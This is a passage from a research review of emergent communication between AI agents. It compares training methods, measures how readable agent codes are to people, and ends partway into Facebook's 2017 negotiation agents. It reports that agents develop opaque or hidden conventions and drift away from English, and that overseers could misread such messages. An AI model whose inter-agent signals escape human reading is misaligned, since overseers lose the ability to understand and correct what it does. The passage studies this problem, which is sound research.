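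When the researchers kept the speakers fixed and trained new listeners, the listeners learned the more compositional codes faster. The correlation between compositionality and learning speed was 0.87 for listeners of the original design but only 0.35 for a different kind of network. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, reached a different conclusion about learning speed, using simulations with hand-made languages. The finding that agents can generalize without a compositional code is better supported, including by later work. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Nikolaus in which the listener could signal that it hadn't understood. With this signal, the agents did better on new objects, but their code became less compositional.

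### Messages that nobody uses

All these measures of structure are calculated only from objects and messages, so they can't show whether the listener uses that structure. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found an extreme case of this problem with a different type of measure, which relates messages to actions. Two agents exchanged messages, then each chose an action. Their rewards depended on both choices. The rewards changed every round, and both agents could see them.

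The researchers calculated how much an agent's message revealed about its own next action. In the smallest games the figure was 0.202, clearly more than random messages would give, and one agent seemed to be announcing what it would do. They then trained agents whose messages they replaced with random ones before delivery. The figure was almost the same, 0.198, even though nothing an agent sent could reach its partner.

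The pattern arose because the same internal layers produced both the action and the message, so the message followed the action as a side effect. Agents with a separate network for messages scored 0.028. Even in the ordinary game, changing a message had practically no effect on the partner's action in 89 percent of the smallest games and 99.9 percent of the largest. An overseer reading these messages could have partly predicted the sender's next action, but would have been wrong to think that the agents were coordinating through them.

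Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the messages and watching what the receiver does. For referential games, they consider success an adequate measure.

### Tasks that give more human-like codes

Some training tasks produce codes closer to human language. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) placed agents on a simulated plane with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to a certain landmark. The agents could use up to 20 symbols. Training slightly penalised each symbol sent and also penalised a large vocabulary.

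The agents developed separate symbols for agents, actions and landmarks, but none for the landmark when there was only one. The symbol for "go" usually came first, because the receiver could start moving before it learned the destination. Mordatch and Abbeel attribute the structure partly to the vocabulary penalty and partly to training on many different situations at once. A low fixed limit on vocabulary worked worse than the penalty, because the agents got stuck using one symbol for several concepts. The task reward was not the only influence on these codes, since in the more complex settings the researchers also rewarded agents for predicting one another's goals, which encourages clear messages.

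Timing and the choice of wrong candidates also affect what messages come to mean. Unger and Bruni (2020), in *Generalizing Emergent Communication*, found that agents in a grid world developed more abstract meanings when they had to wait longer between messages. When Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues drew the wrong candidates at random, things that shared a message tended to be alike. This tendency weakened when they drew things that often appear together, such as sheep with goats, as one would expect from the theory of discrimination games.

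In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, Mu and Goodman (2021) changed what the agents had to talk about. In their ordinary game, the speaker refers to a single object, such as one red triangle. In the set game, the speaker has to pick out ten different red triangles among other shapes. In the concept game, the speaker and listener see different examples, so the message has to convey the category itself. Speakers in the ordinary game used a wide variety of messages for red triangles, while those in the concept game mostly sent the same one, written as *deeee*.

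The researchers then tested all the agents on the ordinary game. The table gives the results, with a measure of how closely messages correspond to concepts (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

| Training game | Success on single objects | Match between messages and concepts | Topographic similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single objects | 98% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sets, same examples | 91% | 0.43 | 0.42 |
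| Concepts, different examples | 83% | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Agents with the more systematic codes scored 7 and 15 points lower on single objects than agents trained on that task. Some of the gap may reflect lack of practice rather than the codes themselves, since the lower-scoring agents had never trained on single objects. Agents trained on single objects scored 56 percent on sets and 50 percent on concepts, where guessing gives 50 percent, so their code was nearly useless for those two tasks.

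Even the concept code was only partly readable. The message for "yellow triangle" combined symbols from "yellow" and "triangle", but the one for "green triangle" used symbols from "green" and none from "triangle". Mu and Goodman trained a model to build messages for new combinations out of the messages for their parts. Listeners were right 70 percent of the time with these messages and 84 percent of the time with the speaker's own. The researchers describe the rules this model learned as "not particularly interpretable".

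Recent work mostly supports the view that design determines the outcome. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* cites evidence that compositional codes appear only when the channel is wide enough to carry them and the network isn't so large that it can memorise instead. Other researchers build compositional structure into training. *CtD* (2026), short for "composition through decomposition", trains agents to break an input into basic concepts before they combine those concepts into messages.

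### From small networks to deployed agents

Small games are good for establishing causes because researchers can change one thing at a time. The memory cut in Kottur's game and the length penalty in Chaabouni's changed the codes in ways that would be hard to trace in a large system. Small games can also show that high reward does not guarantee readability, since one clear counterexample is enough to prove it.

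These experiments can't show how often deployed agents will develop opaque codes, or how much they would lose by using a readable one. Some of the findings may apply only to a particular kind of network. The preference for long messages came from listeners with an older design that reads one symbol at a time, and Chaabouni and colleagues left other designs to later work. In their 2020 experiments, they couldn't get transformers, the design behind today's language models, to play the game successfully.

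Deployed language models also start with human language, including its short common words and compositional phrases. But they have vocabularies of many thousands of tokens and can usually look back over a whole conversation, and Kottur's agents produced their least readable code under those conditions.

Researchers have begun to put language models into the same small games. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) had pairs of models play 200 rounds with eight objects and compared five kinds of memory, measuring topographic similarity over the same 28 pairs of objects as in the calculation above. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) reviews such experiments and describes language-model agents that usually relied on lookup tables and whose codes changed with the design of their memory. Although these agents knew English, they evidently still used the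 kind of code that Kottur's agents had found in 2017.

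## What readability costs when it is trained in

In the experiments so far, readable codes appeared, if at all, as a by-product of the task or of limits on the agents. Researchers can also train for readability directly, by changing the order in which agents learn or by adding terms to the quantity that training maximises. They can then compare these agents' task performance with that of similar agents trained without the change.

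By this measure, making messages more readable can improve task performance, because training often stops short of the optimum and the change may also make the code easier to learn. A readable code that scores higher in such a comparison has outperformed the opaque code that training found, which may not be the best opaque code possible.

### Training the student before the teacher

In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) changed only the order of training. A teacher network is given a concept and chooses examples to convey it, and a student network infers the concept from them. If the two are trained together, they can settle on an arbitrary code, such as a picture of a giraffe for "dog". Milli and colleagues instead trained the student first, on random examples of each concept, then kept it fixed while the teacher learned which examples worked best.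 Because the student had learned to treat examples as ordinary instances of a concept, the teacher had to choose examples that were informative when read that way.

When the concept was a rectangle, the teacher trained with a fixed student gave two points near opposite corners, as human teachers tend to do. A jointly trained pair also used two points, but they had no clear relation to the rectangle. In another task, the concept was a property such as "red", and a sensible teacher shows two pictures that have only that property in common. The teacher with the fixed student did so 87 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for random examples and 0 percent for the jointly trained teacher. The student had to stay fixed, because when it was trained first and both networks then learned together, the examples were no easier to interpret than with joint training from the start.

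People who saw this teacher's pictures classified new ones correctly 76 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for people who saw random examples. The researchers think the student network learned better than people did because people made different assumptions, such as giving too much weight to colour. No group saw the jointly trained teacher's examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much the order of training improved human understanding.

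### VQ-VIB

Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, combined task reward with the two terms of the Information Bottleneck. In their method, called VQ-VIB (vector-quantized variational information bottleneck), the speaker has a codebook of *K* vectors, each of which serves as a word. A message is produced as follows:

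1. A network turns the input into a mean and a spread, which define a cloud of points in the same space as the codebook.
2. The speaker draws a random point from the cloud.
3. The speaker finds the codebook vector nearest to that point and sends it.
4. The listener acts on the vector, while a separate network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input from it.

If a codebook has the vectors (0, 0), (0, 4), (4, 0) and (4, 4), a speaker that draws the point (3.4, 0.2) sends the nearest vector, (4, 0). It sends the same vector for every other point nearest to (4, 0). Training also moves the codebook vectors, and words for similar things tend to end up near each other.

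The agents maximise

λ_U E[U] − λ_I E‖x − x̂‖² − λ_C I(x; c),

where U is the task reward, x the input, x̂ the decoder's copy of it and c the message. The second term penalises uninformative messages, and the third penalises complexity. (Training uses an upper bound on complexity, which is easier to calculate.) Reward alone gives a task-specific code, informativeness alone gives full descriptions, and a penalty on complexity alone gives silence.

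In one test, the listener had to move across a plane to a target that only the speaker could see. As the researchers raised λ_C, the speaker used fewer of its vectors, each for a larger region, and the listener stopped at fewer different places, which made it less precise. Raising λ_I with no penalty on complexity made the agents learn faster and earn more reward, probably because the speaker can learn from the decoder's error even before the listener has learned to respond.

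Agents also named the 330 colour chips of the World Color Survey. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average distance from a human language to the nearest agent code was 0.16 when training used all three terms and 0.42 when it used reward alone. A simpler speaker, whose symbols had no positions in space, also reached 0.16 with the three terms, so the improvement didn't depend on the codebook.

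Part of this improvement may come from how the researchers measured it. They varied λ_C gradually to produce a series of codes, from coarse to fine, and matched each human language to the closest one. Reward alone produced only a narrow range of codes to match. The agents also saw colours in a space based on human perception, as in the study by Carlsson and colleagues.

An experiment with photographs measured the trade-off more clearly. In *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024) trained 270 pairs of agents with different weights on the three terms of the training objective. Both agents saw two objects from the same photograph, and the speaker had to indicate one of them. The researchers then compared the agents' words with the names English speakers gave the objects.

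| Training objective | Success | Distance from English naming | Difference from English in number of words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward alone | 95% | 0.84 | 559 |
| Informativeness alone | 83% | 0.60 | 1,687 |
| Mixture closest to English | 72% | 0.55 | 22 |

Guessing is right 50 percent of the time, so the mixture closest to English lost about half of the reward-only agents' advantage over guessing. A loss is unsurprising because a speaker that sees both objects doesn't have to name either.

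But a more readable code does not always mean a loss of 23 points. Informativeness alone produced most of the gain in similarity, with a loss of 12 points. The other 11 were lost mainly in getting a vocabulary of about the right size. The chosen mixture put a weight of 0.98 on informativeness and only 0.005 on reward, because the researchers picked it for its closeness to English. Even this code was still far from English, and nobody tested whether people could understand it.

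The pressure to be informative may also help agents generalize. *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, a 2022 workshop paper on VQ-VIB, reports that agents under more of this pressure did better on harder tasks and unfamiliar inputs.

### LangGround

VQ-VIB agents never encounter human language during training. *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024) presents LangGround, a method that gives agents English examples to imitate. The researchers first had agents run by the language model GPT-4 play each game while sending one another messages in English. They recorded between 1,893 and 2,550 messages per game, along with what each sender saw and did. An embedding model then turned each message into a vector of 256 numbers, so that messages with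 similar meanings had vectors close together.

The new agents also send vectors of 256 numbers. Whenever an agent's observation and action match an entry in the record, training adds a penalty of

λ(1 − cos(c, h)),

where c is the agent's message and h is the vector of the recorded English one. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. To read a message, a person looks up the recorded sentence with the most similar vector.

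In two of the games, three agents search a grid of 25 squares for a stationary prey and have at most 20 steps to reach it. They can see neighbouring squares in one version, but only their own square in the other. In the third game, three agents with different wire cutters defuse five bombs in five rooms. Li and colleagues compared LangGround with several methods, including:

- IC3Net, which has a similar design but no language term.
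- aeComm, from *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021), which trains agents to send messages from which a network can rebuild what the sender saw.
- Agents that cannot communicate.

LangGround matched the best of the other methods in both prey games. In the bomb game it finished in fewer steps than any of them after the same amount of training, and its results varied less between runs. But the agents couldn't learn the task if the weight λ was too high, and their messages didn't come to resemble English if it was too low.

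The language term may have helped for reasons unrelated to readability. The recorded messages came from competent players, and Li and colleagues say that imitating those messages also guided the agents' actions. The opaque agents didn't have this guidance.

Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effect of learning a language from the effect of communicating in it. Their agents learned to describe what they saw in a small language that the researchers had written for each task, with messages such as "Prey North". Agents that learned this language but couldn't send messages still did better than silent agents that hadn't learned it. Learning to describe their surroundings evidently helped the agents represent them better.

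Agents that could use the language outperformed agents using three kinds of emergent code on all five tasks, although they struggled early in training on one. Their messages averaged 1.19 tokens, while each message in the emergent codes consisted of two or four decimal numbers. But the researchers had put into the language only what they knew the task required, so they had already done part of the work of finding a good protocol.

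Li and colleagues also tested LangGround in new situations by leaving four prey locations out of training. The agents still completed the task at those locations, and their messages had an average similarity of about 0.8 to the English ones. Similarity in unfamiliar situations depended on how many situations the English examples covered. On a larger grid, it was 0.67 when the examples covered three-quarters of all situations and 0.30 when they covered half.

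The test with new partners put two trained agents in a team with one GPT-4 agent. The table shows the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better.

| Trained agents | Prey, neighbouring squares visible | Prey, own square visible | Bombs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGround | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| aeComm | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| No communication | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

The aeComm agents never learned to match English, so their messages were effectively random to GPT-4, but their teams still finished the bomb game sooner than the LangGround teams. Each figure comes from only 24 games with widely varying results, and chance could explain the difference between LangGround and aeComm in all three columns. LangGround's advantage over silent agents is clearer, at least in the last two columns.

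### The three-way balance

LangGround's messages are readable but very long, at 8,192 bits each (256 numbers of 32 bits). *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trilemma" between task performance, efficiency and interpretability. Its method, GLC, compresses each message to 32 bits and trains the agents to make these messages correspond to the vectors of English sentences. Another term in the training objective encourages agents in the same situation to send similar messages.

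| Method | Bits per message | Steps, prey with own square visible | Total bits | Steps, bombs | Total bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aeComm | 24 | 10.6 | 254 | 19.4 | 466 |
| GLC | 32 | 8.7 | 278 | 14.9 | 477 |
| LangGround | 8,192 | 10.8 | 88,474 | 19.1 | 156,467 |

Comparing GLC with aeComm shows the effect of readability more clearly than comparing it with LangGround, because GLC and LangGround were both trained to match English. GLC's messages were a third longer than aeComm's, but its agents finished sooner, so they used only 9 percent more bits in the prey game and 2 percent more in the bomb game. GLC used less than 1/300 as many bits as LangGround.

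Removing the language term from GLC raised the average number of steps in the prey game from 9.1 to 10.9. It also reduced the BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, from 0.65 to 0.04. The language term therefore seems to have helped the agents as well as their readers. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the paper gives averages of 7.6, 8.7 and 9.1 steps for the full method in different comparisons of the same game.

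The best weight for the language term depended on the game. As Du and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 to 1, the average number of steps in the bomb game fell from 22.6 to 21.6 to 20.9. In the prey game, the average fell from 9.9 to 9.6, then rose to 10.2.

GLC also did well with GPT-4 as a partner, finishing the prey game in 14.2 steps compared with 17.7 for aeComm. Its lead in the other two games was small relative to the variation between games.

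### The costs side by side

The next table compares opaque codes with codes whose training favoured readability. The LangGround results come from Du and colleagues, who reran both LangGround and IC3Net. The large grid has 400 squares, ten predators and four prey.

| Task and methods | Opaque code | Code trained towards readability | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs, reward alone or mixture closest to English | 95% success | 72% success | cost |
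| Prey on a large grid, aeComm or LangGround | 58% success | 40% success | cost |
| Message length, aeComm or GLC | 24 bits | 32 bits | cost |
| Rectangle, joint training or student first | conveyed in two points | conveyed in two points | none seen |
| Prey with neighbouring squares visible, IC3Net or LangGround | 5.5 steps | 5.3 steps | little or none |
| Bombs, IC3Net or LangGround | 20.4 steps | 19.1 steps | small gain |
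| Prey with own square visible, IC3Net or LangGround | 15.0 steps | 10.8 steps | gain |
| Prey with own square visible, GLC without or with its language term | 10.9 steps | 9.1 steps | gain |
| Five tasks, emergent codes or taught language | lower performance | higher performance | gain |

Training for readability reduced success most in the photograph game, where the opaque agents were already close to perfect, and improved results mostly where the opaque agents were struggling. IC3Net, for example, needed 15 of the 20 steps allowed when agents saw only their own square. In that game, aeComm took 10.6 steps, about the same as LangGround, without any English examples. Much of LangGround's gain over IC3Net may therefore have come from a second source of guidance in training, which doesn't have to be human language.

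On the large grid, LangGround still did slightly better than IC3Net (40 percent success against 35), but aeComm did much better than both, and GLC did best, with 72 percent. Training method mattered more there than whether the messages resembled English.

### Similarity to English and being understood

LangGround and GLC both use the similarity between agents' messages and the vectors of English sentences as evidence that people could read the messages. This evidence is weak, partly because training rewards that same similarity. Translating a message by looking up the nearest recorded sentence also always produces fluent English, even if the sentence is wrong.

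Li and colleagues give an example of a mistaken message without remarking on the error. When the prey was at (1,1), a location left out of training, one message translated as "Moving up to converge on prey location at (1,0) for capture", which would send a partner who believed it to the wrong square. For (1,3), also left out of training, the example message gave the right square. Average similarity to the English messages was 0.81 for both locations, and the BLEU score was higher for the one with the wrong example (0.41 against 0.27). Sentences about neighbouring squares differ by a single digit, so a measure of overall similarity can miss an error in the prey's location.

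Toquebiau and colleagues tested understanding more directly by forming teams from agents trained in separate runs. Some agents used a version of LangGround's approach, with messages of four numbers. Their success rate fell about as much as that of agents with no language training, even though they had all learned to imitate vectors of the same descriptions. This suggests that similar messages don't ensure understanding. The success rate fell less for agents that had learned to produce and interpret actual words. Differences in how the agents moved may explain part of the drop, since the experiment couldn't separate their effects from those of failed communication.

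The researchers also sent messages such as "north" to the agents that had learned words, and the agents generally became more likely to move in the direction named. This shows that the agents could act on a person's words, but it leaves open whether a person could act on the agents' messages. The results from Li and colleagues and Du and colleagues also leave this open, because both groups used GPT-4 in place of human partners.

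## Tests with human partners

Other experiments have used people as partners to test three different abilities: understanding a message on sight, learning a code through practice, and doing well at a joint task. A person can have one of these without the others. For example, a driver might understand every message from the surrounding cars and still crash because there are too many messages.

### Reading a token from its position

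In most of the small-network experiments, the symbols are all equally different from one another, so knowing what eight of them mean doesn't help in guessing the ninth. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, trained agents whose tokens are points in a space, like the words in VQ-VIB's codebook. The agents played a referential game with photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. They earned the full reward for a correct answer, three-quarters of it for confusing two animals or two vehicles, and nothing for confusing an animal with a vehicle. Random noise also shifted each message slightly before it reached the listener. The agents therefore earn more if they keep the animal tokens close together and far from the vehicle tokens, because the noise then mostly causes mistakes that still earn three-quarters of the reward.

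To test whether people could use this arrangement, the researchers showed online workers a map with eight tokens labelled in English and one unlabelled. They then showed the workers an animal and a vehicle, neither of a kind named on the map, and asked which one the unlabelled token meant. The 253 workers gave 2,093 answers. They were right 70 percent of the time with maps from five separately trained pairs of agents, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were right 66 percent of the time with a map based on a language model's vectors for the English names, and chance could explain the difference (p = 0.07).

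The average includes one failure. People scored between 70 and 79 percent on four of the agents' maps but 49 percent on the fifth, where the animal and vehicle tokens hadn't separated. The pair of agents that produced the fifth map had also earned a low reward in training, so a developer would have had a warning.

This reading test was easy because the choice was always between an animal and a vehicle. People only had to notice which cluster the token was in, and nobody tested whether they could tell a cat from a dog. The researchers had also supplied the categories, using an extra training term that pushed the speaker to use a separate token for each kind of thing, so only the positions of the tokens emerged.

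Tucker and colleagues also tested whether agents could understand people, using tokens fixed at positions taken from a language model. Listeners scored 93 percent when the message was the name of a familiar kind of thing, and 70 percent when it was a description written by an online worker. When the pictures showed kinds of things absent from training, listeners scored 56 percent on workers' descriptions, not far above guessing.

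### Learning a code by using it

Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, gave people time to practise. In their game, a parent searches an 81-square grid for a lost child, who can send one token to indicate where the child is. Agents that had trained together used nine tokens, each for a different patch of the grid, and tokens close together in the agents' token space tended to stand for nearby patches.

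The researchers recruited 106 people online and kept the 76 who finished and passed an attention check. Each played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child, with an agent in the other role. One group used the positional tokens and the other used arbitrary ones. Both groups saw the same map of numbered buttons, but the researchers shuffled the buttons' meanings for each person in the arbitrary group. Nobody was told what any button meant. A person playing the child had to press a button and then watch a replay of where the agent went.

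Teams with positional tokens averaged 12.74 steps, and those with arbitrary tokens averaged 13.64. The gain came from rounds in which the person was the child and sent the token (13.09 steps against 14.54). When the person was the parent and had to interpret the token, the two groups didn't differ significantly. Karten and colleagues suggest that a human parent who gets a confusing message keeps exploring, which would hide some of the benefit of a clearer code.

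The finding that people learned the positional code faster is based on how quickly they pressed a button. When they played the child, their reaction times fell more steadily over the rounds with positional tokens (a correlation of −0.24 with round number) than with arbitrary ones (−0.08). The larger correlation accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in reaction time, and the teams' scores did not visibly improve with practice. No group used English phrases such as "top left", so the experiment can't show how much worse the learned code was than ordinary language.

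In a second game, 126 people each drove a car through a junction. Agents drove the other cars, which the person could not see. The program translated the agents' messages into warning triangles on the person's map, so there was no code to learn. The researchers varied how often the agents sent messages.

| Agents' message rate | People who crossed safely | Average reaction time |
| --- | --- | --- |
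| every step | 74.6% | 1.12 s |
| about half the steps | 80.1% | 0.98 s |
| about 30% of steps | 79.1% | 1.16 s |

Fewer messages helped people but slightly hurt agent-only teams, whose success in a similar junction fell from 95.9 to 93.1 percent as the message limit tightened to 30 percent. The best message rate can therefore depend on whether a team includes a person, even when every message is readable.

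### Languages that people and models make together

In both of these studies, the agents' code was fixed before anyone saw it. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) let both partners change the code as they used it. They compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of language models and 15 mixed pairs. The language model was Llama 3 70B, released in 2024.

The 27 pictures varied in shape, colour and number of items. Each person first studied nonsense words such as "watopo" for 15 of them. The pairs then played four rounds of a referential game with four candidates, so a random guess had a one in four chance of being right. Afterwards, each player named all 27 pictures. The session took about 70 minutes. The researchers did not retrain the model. Its prompt listed pictures and words, and each word it produced replaced the earlier entry for that picture.

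Human pairs improved from 52 percent success in the first round to 80 percent in the last. Mixed pairs reached 66 percent and seemed to still be improving. With 15 pairs in each group, the true difference between human and mixed pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 26 percentage points. Model pairs communicated well from the first round but didn't improve.

The model pairs often gave several pictures the same name, so only 62 percent of their labels were unique, compared with 84 percent for human pairs. The model pairs also used longer words. On both measures, the languages of the mixed pairs were closer to those of human pairs than to those of model pairs, though some resemblance is expected when one partner is a person. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner, but acknowledge that the result may depend on the prompt format and on how the model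 chose its words.

The codes people made weren't always good. Some people repeated a word to show number, so "pufepufe" meant two green shapes. This would quickly become impractical with larger numbers. In all three groups, higher topographic similarity was associated with greater success. This link is stronger than the one Chaabouni and colleagues found in small networks between structure and success on new objects, although the partners here were communicating about pictures they had already practised with.

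### Conventions hidden in the moves

In many tasks, agents also communicate through what they do. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see their partner's cards but not their own. They try to play the cards of five colours in order, for up to 25 points, and lose after three mistakes. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out, for example, all of the partner's blue cards. Hints and moves can also have extra meanings that the rules don't mention.

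Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found agents that did this in incompatible ways. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, call such arbitrary conventions "handshakes". They don't lower the score when an agent plays with the partner it trained with, for the same reason that thousands of codes tie in the eight-object game.

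Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game that has ten levers. Two players who can't talk each choose a lever, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the 1-point levers. Two such agents from different training runs will match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points, whereas two agents that both choose the 0.9 lever always get 0.9.

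Their method, other-play, trains each agent to maximise

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi the relabellings are the 120 ways to rename the five colours. Training works like this:

1. Before each practice game, the program renames the colours separately for each agent.
2. An agent hints at what it sees as blue, and its partner sees the same cards as, say, red.
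3. A convention that gives blue hints a special meaning fails, so the agents stop using it.
4. Conventions that don't depend on a particular colour continue to earn points and survive.

The table shows the average scores. The auxiliary task trains an agent to predict whether each of its own cards is safe to play or discard.

| Training method | With training partner | With agents from other runs |
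| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and auxiliary task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Removing these conventions with other-play improved the score with unfamiliar agents by 12.8 points and reduced the score with the training partner by only 0.04.

Some secret conventions can survive other-play's renaming. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", so renaming the colours made no difference. Other-play also needs signals whose meaning is not entirely arbitrary. In Hanabi, a blue hint always identifies the blue cards, whatever else the players take it to mean. If the eight-object game used single letters as messages and the program renamed them separately for speaker and listener, the messages would carry no information and the listener would be right one time in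 eight. Designers must also specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and Cui and colleagues note that finding them is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn approximate symmetries, including some that go beyond relabelling.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game of Hanabi with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The players knew the game but weren't experts, and they had no information about the agents beforehand. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points earned before a loss. They ran out of lives in 45 percent of games with the other-play agent and 85 percent with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The 6.6-point gap in average score is uncertain by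 about 3 points either way.

Agents' scores with other agents predicted their scores with people poorly. The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 points with separately trained agents of the same design, more than twice its score with the club members. A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), had 241 people play four games with each of two Hanabi agents. The agents that did best with other agents weren't necessarily the teammates people rated highest. Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that discourages agents from reading hidden conventions into a partner's moves.

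### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe, and alliances are almost essential. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk, and they reveal their orders simultaneously. One player's unit can support another's attack, but the support works only if it matches the attack exactly. Players use support orders to signal that they want to cooperate.

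Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with, it beat top human players. In the seven-player game, an equal share of the points is 14.3 percent. A single DORA playing with six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, scored 11.0 percent, while a single SearchBot playing with six DORAs scored 1.1 percent.

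DORA also failed with agents trained in exactly the same way, so its conventions weren't simply better than human ones. Each training run had settled on its own way of playing. When researchers put one DORA among six copies from another run, it scored 7.5 percent, and 3.2 percent with the roles reversed.

### Training with a pull towards human play

Human-regularised training addresses this by penalising an agent for departing from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate human games. Their agents then maximise

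u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ),

where u is the expected score, π the agent's strategy, τ the imitation network's strategy, and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. LangGround's penalty works in a similar way, but on messages.

If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best solution gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected score. Suppose people choose move A 90 percent of the time and move B 10 percent, and B's expected score is 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ at 1, the agent plays B 11 percent of the time, about as often as people do. With λ at 0.1 this rises to 23 percent, and at 0.01 to more than 99.9 percent. The agent abandons a human habit only when the gain is large compared with λ. When two moves are equally good, it favors the one people play more often,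 so the penalty settles ties that self-play leaves to chance.

The agent Diplodocus uses a range of values of λ to predict how the players will act, then mostly chooses its own moves with a very low value. It therefore predicts that others will play much as people do, but plays more strongly itself. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) had earlier shown that this kind of search, with a suitable λ, predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation and scored much higher.

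Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. The table gives average scores, and those from games with people include one standard error.

| Agent | Use of human data | With people | With a mix of other agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
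| Diplodocus-High | penalty during training and play | 27% ± 4 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | same, with a weaker penalty allowed in training | 26% ± 4 | 29% |
| BRBot | learned the best reply to imitated play | 23% ± 4 | 18% |
| DORA | none | 13% ± 3 | 13% |

Both versions of Diplodocus scored about twice as much as DORA. The results with people don't clearly separate them from BRBot, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, though the games with other agents do. DORA's 13 percent is close to an equal share, so its way of playing lost it the advantage it might have had over people, but it could still compete with them.

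An agent that first learned to imitate human play but then trained freely against itself scored only 15 percent in the games with other agents, and its moves became less human-like as training went on.

The agents' high scores didn't show whether they cooperated well. Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent was which, and all three named a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with. But they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-High's ability to cooperate "low", while another called it "very strong". The first expert preferred Diplodocus-Low partly because its changes of alliance seemed predictable, and so possibly exploitable.

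The same approach works in Hanabi. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports two large experiments in which its agent played better with people than one trained to respond optimally to a model imitating human play. The approach needs many human games, which other-play doesn't. Human experts did surprisingly poorly with a varied group of strangers, so a perfect score is the wrong standard for an agent meeting a new partner.

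### Practice and feedback

Most of these people had little time with the agents. The board game club members played one game of Hanabi with each agent, the people in the larger Hanabi study played four, and the online workers who read token maps took about a minute per question. More practice might have helped, since the mixed pairs in the language experiment were still improving when it ended. But the codes were tiny, with nine or ten tokens in the studies of positional tokens, and nobody tested whether people could remember a code the next day or use one with hundreds of tokens.

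None of the experiments had people do the same task with both an unrestricted code and plain English, so they can't show how much readability helps a human partner. They also provide little evidence about people who only watch. A partner finds out from a failed round that a message meant something else, as the people playing the lost child did when they saw the agent walk the wrong way. Someone supervising a team of agents may see only that the agents succeeded, and could keep misreading their messages indefinitely.

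## Agents that start from English and drift away from it

Diplodocus stayed close to human play because its training penalised departures from it. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained agents to bargain in English and needed something similar, because the agents drifted away from English.

### Facebook's negotiation agents

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Mike Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two agents negotiate how to divide a shared set of five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each agent has its own private values for the items, and the whole set is worth 10 points to each. Some items are worth something to both agents, so they can't both score 10. They exchange messages until one of them signals a deal, and then each separately records the agreed division. If the two records differ, both score zero.

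The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then practised for reward. For each word an agent had written, training calculated

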